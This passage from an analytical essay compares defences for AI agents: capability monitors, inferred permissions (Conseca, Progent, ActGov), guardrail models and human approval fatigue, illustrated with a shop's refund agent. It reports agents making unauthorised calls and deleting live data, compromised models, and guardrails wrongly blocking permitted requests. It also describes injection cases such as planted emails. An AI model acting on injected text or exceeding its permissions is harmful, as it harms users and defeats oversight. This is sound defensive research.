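Without a defence, the smaller model also made unauthorised calls in 40% of ordinary episodes, where no attacker was present. Task-bound capabilities reduced this to zero and raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 50% to 71%, apparently because the agent could continue with the task after a wrong call was blocked. The larger model made no such calls and completed 99% of its tasks either way. The study ran 78 ordinary episodes for each defence instead of the planned 104, so these completion figures are less precise than intended.

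A more serious reservation about the monitor's low rates is that the strictest monitor was given exactly the set of permissions that the oracle uses to judge success. The paper acknowledges that the monitor's near-zero failure rate on the attacks it covers is partly a result of this test design. A shop has no such set and must work out for itself what each task should permit. Both models are also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the paper says that its results support no conclusions about frontier models.

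### What the authors assumed

Much of the paper concerns a simulated model. Its chance of obeying an injected instruction follows the formula

$$P(\text{obey}) = \sigma(a_0 + u + bs - \delta),$$

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's basic susceptibility is *a₀*, *u* is an adjustment for the task, *s* is the strength of the attack, *b* is the weight given to that strength, and *δ* is the effect of the defence in the prompt. The authors chose the values. They also assumed that a defence in the prompt weakens as an attacker keeps trying.

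The paper's own data contradicted two of these assumptions. According to the formula, stronger attacks should succeed more often. The authors tried six levels of attack on the 1.5B model, and the success rate rose from 4% at the weakest level to 50% at the third, then fell back to 4% or below. The levels turned out to be different kinds of wording that don't fall on a single scale of strength. In the same check, a warning in the prompt had no detectable effect. The authors didn't keep the raw outputs from this run, so nobody can re-examine them.

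The data also don't support the claim that persistence defeats every defence based on prompts and detectors. In the simulation, every such defence failed in every campaign. But the paper also uses the real models' success rates to calculate how often an attacker would succeed given ten attempts with the best available attack. Against the prompt warning alone, the attacker would succeed in 91% of cases with the smaller model and 85% with the larger. Against spotlighting and the detector, the figures were 38% and 0%. These calculations assume that the attacker repeats a fixed attack, so they don't show how the detector would perform against someone who studied it and adapted.

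A fully compromised model was assumed to always obey the attacker and try every attack in the collection, so any defence that relies on the model's cooperation fails by definition. The task-bound capabilities still prevented every action with a severity of 8 or more. Some unauthorised effect got through in 23% of episodes, with an average harm of 0.69 out of 10.

The human reviewer is simulated too. The chance that the reviewer catches a harmful request is

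$$h = 0.9 \times \max(0.3,\ 1 - 0.3L) \times 0.93^k,$$

where *L* is the average number of harmless requests for each task and *k* counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the requests already sent in that episode. With 0.6 harmless requests per task, the reviewer catches 74% of harmful ones at first and 36% after ten earlier attempts.

The paper combined this reviewer with taint tracking, so that less severe actions also needed approval after the agent had read untrusted material. It then added an approval budget, which automatically denies requests beyond a fixed number per episode. The table shows some of the results for a compromised model.

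| Simulated set-up | Episodes with a severe action | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Task-bound capabilities only | 0% | 0.69 |
| Capabilities, reviewer and taint | 0% | 0.26 |
| Reviewer and taint, no monitor | 100% | 10.00 |
| Reviewer and taint, no monitor, budget of two | 37% | 4.40 |
| Reviewer and taint, no monitor, budget of one | 17% | 2.25 |

Asking the reviewer only about severe actions added nothing to the strictest monitor, which already blocked them. The benefit came from asking about permitted actions that might have false content, which took about 0.57 requests per ordinary task. If taint tracking failed completely, average harm returned to 0.69, the same as with the monitor alone.

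Without a monitor, a compromised model got a severe action past the reviewer in 93% of episodes, even when neither workload nor repetition affected the reviewer's chance of an error. This happened because each new request gave the reviewer another chance to miss the action. A budget limits the number of those chances. A budget of one reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 4.1 percentage points, and a budget of two reduced it by only 0.1.

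These experiments used no human reviewers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the shop's staff would perform. The argument about repeated chances is stronger because it applies to any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes. It supports having a monitor check requests before the reviewer sees them and limiting how often the agent may ask.

### Models now resist most injections

One objection is that successful prompt injections are becoming rare. Developers have made models better at resisting them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that the company tested its own product against prompt injections before changing the default. If the attack hardly ever works, the shop may have better uses for its programmer's time.

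A low success rate applies to each attempt, though, and sending emails costs an attacker almost nothing. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends a thousand emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance may be lower if the attacker keeps resending the same text, because those attempts are less independent. It may be higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

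Resistance to injections also doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes. Neither Lemkin nor Yue described an attacker, and the smaller Qwen model made unauthorised calls without one. Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and tells users not to use it in place of review for sensitive operations.

The objection still holds for low-stakes, reversible actions. If an agent misfiles one customer email in a thousand, someone can move it back, so an instruction in the prompt may be enough. Better resistance also helps when there is a monitor, because fewer bad proposals reach it. When Aljumaily and colleagues combined the strictest monitor with spotlighting and the detector, no attack succeeded on either model. But the smaller model completed only 44% of ordinary tasks with this combination, compared with 71% with the monitor alone.

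### Fixed rules are incomplete and block useful work

A programmer can't foresee every harmful action or every legitimate one. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the average harm from a compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62 when the strictest monitor had only 80% of its rules, and to 3.21 when it had 60%. Adding the reviewer and taint tracking helped at both levels but did not make up for the missing rules. Anthropic has a list of allow rules that are too broad for auto mode, and says any such list will be incomplete. Strict rules can also reduce what an agent gets done. On one benchmark, a system called CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

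Part of the answer is that a rule can hold an action for review as well as allow or block it. The shop's refund check holds larger payments for staff approval, so an unusual but legitimate refund is delayed rather than refused.

It also helps to place the limit where an action has few forms. A refund has an order number, an amount and a recipient, and a programmer can say what each may be. A command line accepts an enormous variety of text. Aljumaily and colleagues nevertheless count commands, along with industrial settings and configuration changes, among the actions whose possible forms a programmer can list. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, which calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments fragile. Claude Code also lets deny and ask rules match a single input value, but doesn't let allow rules do so, because one acceptable value doesn't make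 the whole call safe.

The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by giving its support agent a refund tool and no command line. A coding agent needs a command line to build and test software. Fixed rules can still protect a few important things, such as the live database, but a person, a classifier or a policy written for the task has to deal with the rest. The argument for out-of-band limits is therefore strongest for effects that the owner can name in advance.

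### A permitted action can carry false content

The false pressure report is the clearest example of this objection. An email to an approved address can likewise contain a harmful link. At the shop, a customer can request a €45 refund for a lamp that arrived in perfect condition, and the refund will pass the check.

Aljumaily and colleagues accept that checking the arguments further would not solve this. They recommend sending such actions to a person when the agent has read untrusted material. That works only if the person can tell whether the content is true. An employee who sees "€45, broken lamp" has no more information than the agent had, unless the request comes with a photograph or the customer's earlier claims.

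A monitor can still limit how much a customer gains from a false claim. The dishonest customer gets €45 rather than €4,500, and a limit on refunds per customer would prevent a second claim. A shop may find that loss acceptable, much like shoplifting.

The same reasoning is less reassuring for a report that other people will act on. Aljumaily and colleagues rate every written file at 3 out of 10 for harm, regardless of its content, and the low average harm of 0.69 depends partly on that rating. If an engineer keeps a plant running because of a false pressure reading, the harm could be far greater than 3. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who considers false content more serious should require approval at a lower threshold. The objection therefore still holds for actions whose harm comes from their content, because limiting recipients or amounts does not replace checking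 the facts.

### A badly written rule fails every time

Unlike a model's mistakes, which vary from one run to the next, a mistaken rule produces the same result each time. If the owner types 500 instead of 50 on the administration page, the service will pay every refund of up to €500 that the agent proposes. An employee, or even a model, might have noticed something odd. An attacker who finds a gap in a rule can also keep using it until someone closes it.

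The consistency also helps the programmer. A fault that occurs every time is easy to reproduce, and the same test will confirm that it has been fixed. For example, anyone can run the 33 variants from Aljumaily and colleagues against a monitor after each change and get a definite count. A model that refused an attack yesterday may obey a slightly different wording today, and the owner has to measure it again whenever the developer releases a new version.

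This answer assumes that someone does the testing and includes inputs an attacker might choose. The naive checks looked as good as the hardened ones until the attacker varied the calls. Before the agent handles its first real email, the shop's programmer should therefore try amounts just above the limit, negative amounts, amounts in another currency and several small refunds on one order.

Testing the code won't reveal that the owner meant 50 and typed 500. To guard against that mistake, the shop needs another limit that doesn't depend on the same number, such as a daily maximum set in the owner's account with the payment provider. If the maximum is €1,000, the provider stops further refunds once the day's total reaches that amount, even if the shop's own check would allow them.

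## Permissions inferred from the request

Fixed limits don't adjust to what the user is trying to do, which often determines whether an action is acceptable. For example, a shop owner who limits refunds to €1,000 a day will want to refund far more than that the day after recalling a faulty kettle. Several research groups have therefore tried to infer an agent's permissions from each request.

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue that whether an agent should delete an email, for example, depends on the email's contents, whether the user wants to clear out junk or erase something sensitive, and whether the account is for work or private use. Rules written in advance are therefore too strict for some tasks and too loose for others, and asking the user every time is tiring. They conclude that an agent needs finer-grained permissions as it takes on more kinds of task.

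This argument is weak for the shop's support agent, which does one job with a few tools, but much stronger for a general assistant. The owner might have one that can read her mail and files, look up orders, send messages and issue refunds. "Summarise this week's complaints" and "take care of today's refunds" require very different permissions, and a fixed list that covers both would grant more than either task needs.

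A model can help set those permissions in three ways. It can judge each proposed action itself, draft a task-specific policy that ordinary code then enforces, or sort facts about the request into fixed categories that a written policy maps to permissions.

### A model judges each action

In the simplest arrangement, a second model checks whether the user has authorised an action before the agent's tools carry it out, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Engineers call this kind of reviewer a guardrail.

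In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether guardrails respond to authorisation or only to how risky an action sounds. They wrote fifty scenarios, each with one fixed operation and four versions of the evidence about who had permitted it. A manager's delegation might be active in one version and revoked in another. Two versions permit the operation and two forbid it, so a reviewer that always blocks gets half wrong. Three annotators with security experience labelled all 200 versions and agreed unanimously on 186.

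Eight guardrails then judged 160 of these versions. The open-weights model Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning mode on, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard both judged all 160 correctly. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B let through 6 of the 80 forbidden operations and blocked 15 of the 80 permitted ones. Nvidia's Nemotron let through 58 forbidden operations. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, let through 72, so being able to detect harmful content seems to be of little use for judging permission.

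Safeguard did not repeat its perfect score on a second test of 1,215 requests, taken from the public examples of two access-control systems. The systems' own software determined the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B was correct on 99.1% of the requests, but Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 that should have been permitted. Requiring both models to agree eliminated Qwen3.5-27B's only wrong approval but caused another 171 permitted requests to be denied.

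Some of the apparent caution came from formatting errors. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for structured reasons along with its verdict, it gave an unusable answer in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run, and each unusable answer blocked the operation. Forcing the output into a valid format fixed this but changed which permitted requests were allowed. In one run, the model with forced formatting blocked a $75 refund covered by an employee's active $100 delegation, though it had allowed that refund when asked only for a verdict.

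A program that compares 75 with 100 doesn't make that mistake. The best reviewers in this study are good enough to be useful, but an owner can't tell from one test how a reviewer will do on her own cases. Each case in the study was also a single decision with the relevant evidence laid out, whereas an assistant's evidence may be scattered over a long job.

### A model drafts the policy and code enforces it

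Conseca, a system that Tsai and Bagdasarian built at Google, uses a model once, before the agent starts, to write a policy for that specific task. The model reads the user's request, the tool descriptions and some context that the developer has declared trustworthy, such as the user's name and list of contacts. Code then checks each proposed action against the policy. If it denies an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

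In one example, Alice asks the agent to read her unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The drafted policy permits sending an email only if it is from Alice, goes to addresses at her company, and has "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting any email. Each constraint comes with a one-sentence explanation that a person can check.

The policy-writing model doesn't receive the emails, so an instruction planted in one can't change the policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested this with an email containing an instruction to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. An agent without a policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise her mail. With a policy from Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

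They also gave the agent 20 file and email tasks, five times each. It completed 14.0 on average with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with one that forbade all changes, because every task required a change. With Conseca, the agent completed about as many tasks as with the loose fixed policy, and Conseca also blocked the unwanted forwarding. This is thin evidence for inferred permissions, since it rests on one planted email and tasks the researchers made up, and they call the results preliminary.

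Conseca's designers acknowledge a drawback of keeping the policy writer away from the emails. If the user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the permissions depend on an email that the policy writer isn't allowed to read. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects more generally that Conseca's guarantees rely on the policy-writing model being safe.

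*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles cases like the manager's email by letting the policy change during the task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so a model proposes adding the tools for this. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting messages to that name.

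Before any such change takes effect, a solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. Let *A(P)* be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* permits. A new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

that is, if it permits nothing that the old one didn't. Restricting the Slack recipient passes this test. Adding the Slack tool fails it and needs approval, and so would adding a tool to send the user's inbox to a stranger because an email said so. The model that drafts the change may be fooled, but it can't enlarge the set by itself. An organisation can also write fixed policies that come first, and a call that those forbid stays forbidden whatever the task policy permits.

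On AgentDojo, a benchmark with prompt injections in emails, web pages and files, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The approver in that run accepted every expansion automatically, so the reduction came from the policies that GPT-4o drafted and the code that enforced them, not from the rule about expansions. The first policy, without any updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%, and a human reviewer brought it to zero.

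Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that approval would require little effort from users. That may be true of AgentDojo, where many requests are clear about what the task requires. An assistant that works from other people's emails may find that it needs additional permissions much more often.

### A model fills in a record and a written policy decides

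Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, leave less to the model. They draw up a fixed catalogue of facts about an action, each with a short list of possible values, and write the policy in terms of those facts. The system works in five steps:

1. Before the agent goes into use, a model drafts rules from the tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and records of attacks.
2. A solver looks for gaps in the rules. Administrators review the result, and the rules are then frozen.
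3. When a task arrives, the system uses the user's original request to set the tools and resources that the task may involve.
4. When the agent proposes a call, the system fills in a record of facts about it. Code supplies whatever it can compute, such as whether the action sends something out. A model supplies what takes reading, such as whether a recipient came from the user, from a trusted document or from injected text.
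5. Code applies the frozen rules to the record and allows the call, denies it or sends it for approval.

In the second step, the solver asks whether

$$\exists\, r, v:\ \mathrm{Domain}(r) \wedge P(r,v) \wedge \neg S(r,v).$$

The solver checks whether there is any possible record *r* for which the rules *P* give a decision *v* that breaks a safety requirement *S*. The number of possible records is finite, so the solver can rule this out completely.

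The proof covers the rules but not the facts the model records. If the model wrongly records that a stranger's bank account came from the user, the rules will treat it that way every time. This still improves on the guardrails because the model answers a narrow question with a few possible answers, and a person can look up afterwards which answer was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with Progent and other defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. These are the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent. Task completion was measured in runs without an attack.

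| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 6.1% | 77% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 82% | 0.8% | 22% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 76% | 0% | 60% | 0.7% |
| ActGov with the other benchmark's policy | 22% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Progent reduced task completion less than ActGov did on AgentDojo but far more on AgentDyn, where it is harder to tell from the request what the task will need. This fits the concern about the 6%. But Zhang and colleagues ran the competing systems themselves, and their figures for those systems may be too low. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in the comparison mentioned earlier, while their adaptation of it completed at most 31% on AgentDojo and none on AgentDyn.

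The bottom row matters most to anyone considering such a system. It shows that a policy written for one set of tasks stopped every attack on the other set, but also blocked nearly all the work. This happened because the rule catalogue has separate entries for actions such as overwriting code on GitHub and booking travel. Even the better figures may overstate ActGov's performance, because Zhang and colleagues split pairs of task and attack between training and testing, so the same user task could appear in both. A shop would have to build its own catalogue and keep it up to date. That might take a programmer a few days for an agent that mostly pays refunds, but the work would never be finished for the owner's general assistant.

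### How well a model can tell what a task needs

Scores on these benchmarks depend on both the quality of the inference and everything else that can go wrong in a task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures the inference alone. A classifier reads the description of an office task and predicts which of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, the task requires. The data are 600 synthetic tasks from an imaginary company with six departments, 500 for training and 100 for testing.

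Noyan compared RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on the 500 tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model given a description of the permissions and six examples. Haiku withheld at least one necessary permission in fewer of the test tasks (11%, compared with 21% for RoBERTa-large) but granted at least one unnecessary permission in more of them (42%, compared with 23%).

Noyan decided beforehand that a usable classifier should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be correct, averaged over the 15 types. No setting of either model met both conditions. All the test tasks were legitimate, and Noyan warns that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker can influence the task description.

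A different use of the same idea is to train the agent itself to ask for less. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, gave each of 2,000 tasks a profile of the authority it needs, with scores for such things as changing data, running code and reading secrets. For each run, they computed the excess

$$\Delta = \max(z_{\text{used}} - z_{\text{needed}},\ 0)$$

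separately for each kind of authority, and they trained a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to finish tasks while keeping the excess low. On 500 tasks held back from training, the share of runs that succeeded safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and the share with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%.

These numbers come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run reached 98% and the other two about 86%. Tu and Tu say that such training doesn't replace permission gates or sandboxes, and their method shows why. They could measure excess only because they had written down what each task needed, and a harness has to guess this when a new request arrives. They also cite AuthBench, a test in which leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that tasks didn't need. Noyan found the same two errors.

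### "Take care of today's refunds"

The owner types this to her assistant one morning. The queue holds eleven requests for less than €50 each and one for €400, for an espresso machine.

Her instruction identifies what the assistant should work on, but doesn't show that she has decided to pay this customer €400. The €400 request is one of today's refunds, so her words could be read as authorising it. But "take care of" can also mean check, answer or sort out, and she may not have known that the espresso machine was in the queue.

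A guardrail would have to pick one of these readings. In Jing and colleagues' scenarios, the evidence included a permission whose scope and status the reviewer could check. Here there is no amount to compare with €400, and two reviewers could disagree without either misreading anything.

Conseca would have to write its policy before anyone had looked at the customers' emails. It might permit refunds up to the price of the order, which would allow the €400 refund for the espresso machine. Progent guarantees that permissions won't grow without approval, but the outcome still depends on the first policy, which is a guess. If that policy permits refunds up to €50, the €400 refund is an expansion and needs approval. If it permits refunds of any size, the €400 refund is already allowed and the solver won't flag it.

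Under a written policy with fixed categories, a model would record that the task involves paying refunds, code would find that 400 exceeds the limit of 50, and the rule for that combination would send the payment to a person for approval. The owner would have decided this once, when she set the limit, so no model would have to decide it again for each vague request. The request therefore covers handling the espresso machine refund but not paying it. The assistant can pay the eleven small refunds and ask about the twelfth.

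### Narrow but never widen

The natural compromise is to use both kinds of permission and let through only what both allow:

$$A_{\text{effective}} = A_{\text{stored}} \cap A_{\text{inferred}}$$

A wrong inference can then remove permissions but never add any beyond the stored limits. If the owner asks for a summary of complaints, the assistant loses the refund tool for that task. If a planted instruction leads the model to infer that the task requires a €5,000 refund, the stored limit still holds the payment.

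In Noyan's experiment, an agent started with all 15 permissions, weighted by risk. Limits by department removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so it overstates the benefit. Still, the gap suggests that inference adds most where the stored limits are broad, as they must be for a general assistant. Inference has little left to remove from the support agent, which has few tools and a €50 limit.

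In the same experiment, the classifier withheld a necessary permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks. Combining it with the department limits raised the number to 23. In the two additional tasks, the classifier correctly granted a permission that the department's limit wrongly left out, and the "never widen" half of the rule blocked that permission.

If the owner wrote "refund Mrs Visser's espresso machine, €400", the payment service would hold the refund, even though hardly anyone would misread the request. If she were at her desk, she could approve it with one click. If she had gone on holiday and left the assistant to run overnight, Mrs Visser would wait several days for her money. That delay is a reason to choose the stored limits with care, and perhaps to give the owner a separate, authenticated way to raise one for a single order. It doesn't justify letting a model raise them, because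 a model that can do so on a clear request can also do so after misreading a vague one.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) similarly advises in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that developers can't rely on a language model to classify a request's risk if the model has read the same untrusted content, because that content may cause it to classify the request as low-risk. Fixed logic should make the final decision, and the model's classification can be one input that this logic checks again. As a baseline, AWS recommends letting agents read without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

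Under that baseline, a person would have to approve even the €30 lamp. The shop's owner can reasonably make an exception for small sums, because her limits cap the loss and her staff's time costs money too. Ignoring the advice about models is harder to justify, and ActGov follows it only in part. ActGov's rules are fixed, but some of the facts they depend on come from a model that has read the untrusted text, and the rules can't correct that model's mistakes.

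For refunds, the shop can follow the advice completely by letting the model add a staff review but never remove one. The code sends a €30 claim to a member of staff if the model flags it, and sends a €400 claim to a member of staff even if the model doesn't.

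## Immediate approval by a person who is present

With immediate approval, a person decides on a single action before it takes effect. For example, when the shop's code sends the €400 refund for the espresso machine to a member of staff, the agent can stop and wait for her answer.

Other arrangements also involve a person, but nobody has to approve each action before it happens. With a notification, the €400 payment goes ahead whether or not the staff member reads the message. An allow rule grants approval in advance, so if she chooses "don't ask again" on Monday, nobody looks at Thursday's refund before the money leaves. Review afterwards, such as reading a log of refunds each evening, can reveal a bad payment but can't prevent it, so it suits changes that the shop can undo.

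### What the approver needs

The staff member is a real check on the refund only if she understands what it will do, has time to think about it, can easily refuse, and gets few enough requests to keep reading them.

A coding agent's actions are often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. A refund is easier to understand, but the information a person needs may not be part of the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. The staff member can't tell that a colleague refunded the machine last week unless the screen includes the order's history.

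The approver usually has little time because they have other work to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a user who must judge the agent's accuracy and the safety and possible consequences of each step while pursuing her own goal. At the shop, the request may arrive while customers are queuing at the till.

If the only way to refuse an action is to stop the job, refusing also halts the rest of the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Otherwise a user who rejects one command may soon face a slightly different command with the same purpose. It also helps if the approver can correct a request. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety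 Research Priorities* (2026), AWS's agent service has one form of approval for simple confirmation and another that lets the person change the details or add information. With the second form, the staff member could reduce the amount for a missing milk jug from €400 to €40.

Too many requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* shows that the problem predates agents, citing research from the early 2010s in which few users paid attention to or understood permission screens when installing an app, and in which people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate.

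### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment comparing how well people and the classifier in auto mode check an agent's commands. The company was about to make auto mode Claude Code's default on most plans.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

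The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Anthropic also says that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
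| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the human reviewer and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone. A tired human reviewer adds very little to a good automatic check, at least for commands like these.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably contributed, but there may also be a selection effect. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the study chose when to make the swap.

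The 13.6% is harder to apply to ordinary work. The testers did not own the code and would have lost nothing if a command deleted it, whereas a programmer who sees her own database named in a prompt has more reason to stop. It is also unclear how well the testers could read shell commands, since they are professional testers in Anthropic's text but developers in the chart caption that Willison transcribes. However, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and the command was meant to be obvious.

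Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison, and it defined which commands counted as clearly dangerous. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but a classifier should be best at catching obvious danger. The gap might be much smaller for commands that are harmless in one project and disastrous in another. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approval, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

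Anthropic's second comparison does involve people's own projects. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. But users chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval because their work is riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary use.

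Anthropic was more moderate in its earlier article on how it built auto mode, where it called the mode arguably a regression for someone who approves every action carefully.

### Two hundred prompts a day

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; it had earlier reported 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading.

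The approval rate alone can't support that conclusion. Suppose an agent asks its user to approve 200 commands a day, two of which are dangerous. A careful user refuses both, along with four harmless commands she thinks are unnecessary, and approves the other 194, or 97%. A careless user who reads nothing and refuses six commands at random also approves 97%, but on about 94% of days he approves both dangerous ones.

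In general, if *d* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *r* the chance that the user refuses a dangerous one and *s* the chance that she refuses a harmless one, then

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - dr - (1-d)s.$$

If 1% of prompts are dangerous, a person who refuses every dangerous command has an approval rate only one percentage point lower than someone who approves them all but treats harmless commands the same way. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, the difference is a hundredth of a point. The approval rate depends almost entirely on how often people refuse harmless commands, which has little to do with safety.

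The placed command is better evidence because it measures *r* directly. If the user with 200 prompts refused dangerous commands at the testers' rates, 17% among the first 50 prompts and 5% among the other 150, she would refuse 8% overall. She would approve about 1.84 of the two dangerous commands each day and stop one roughly every six days. The true rate of dangerous prompts may be far below 1%, and she may read her own prompts more carefully than a paid tester does. Both would mean fewer accidents, though a lower rate of danger would also give her less practice in spotting it.

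The 39% for plans suggests that people engage with a request when it gives them something to think about. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step, since a user may reject a plan just because she wants the work done differently.

Users who tire of approval prompts may turn them off, so their settings are better evidence of fatigue than their approval rate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Most of these rules permit any program in Python or a similar language, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent to permitting every command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions`, which turns off almost all prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 80 reports in which the user had turned on automatic approval, and explains that the alternative was often hundreds of prompts in a session.

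### What coding-agent users report

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed users they recruited through social media, referrals and the survey platform Prolific in August and September 2026. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones.

Of the 203 respondents, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. The combined figure is higher because it includes anyone who often skips close review for even one kind, for example someone who reads every request except those for web access.

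Respondents who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Respondents who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't compensate with other safeguards. Yet the most common safeguard in the survey, reported by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions.

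The respondents reported these habits themselves. Approval without close review can be sensible for a familiar or low-risk action, so Wu and colleagues don't treat it as a mistake. They didn't ask about allow rules, so some respondents may rarely see a prompt for the actions they trust most.

Some users may be watching the agent instead. In the survey, 57% said they follow its output and step in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic usage study which found that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Wu and colleagues cite the same study as finding that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Watching is a reasonable way to catch a misunderstanding, which 65% gave as a reason for stepping in, but a user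 is unlikely to react in time to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

### People who refused more often

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports less discouraging results from a different population. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them.

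One group of 34 people decided on every action. They refused the seven overreaching actions 59.6% of the time and approved the necessary ones 94.1% of the time. Another group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information). The table shows the share of each group that approved an action when prompted about it.

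| Action beyond the task | Decided on every action | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

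The people who decided on every action clearly distinguished between a phone call and a public post. Without the airport call, which many travellers would welcome, their refusal rate rises to about 68%. Compared with Anthropic's testers, they had the advantage of reading plain descriptions instead of commands, seeing 18 prompts instead of 50 or more, and meeting a questionable action every two or three prompts. The study can't separate the effects of these advantages, but it shows that people sometimes review what they approve.

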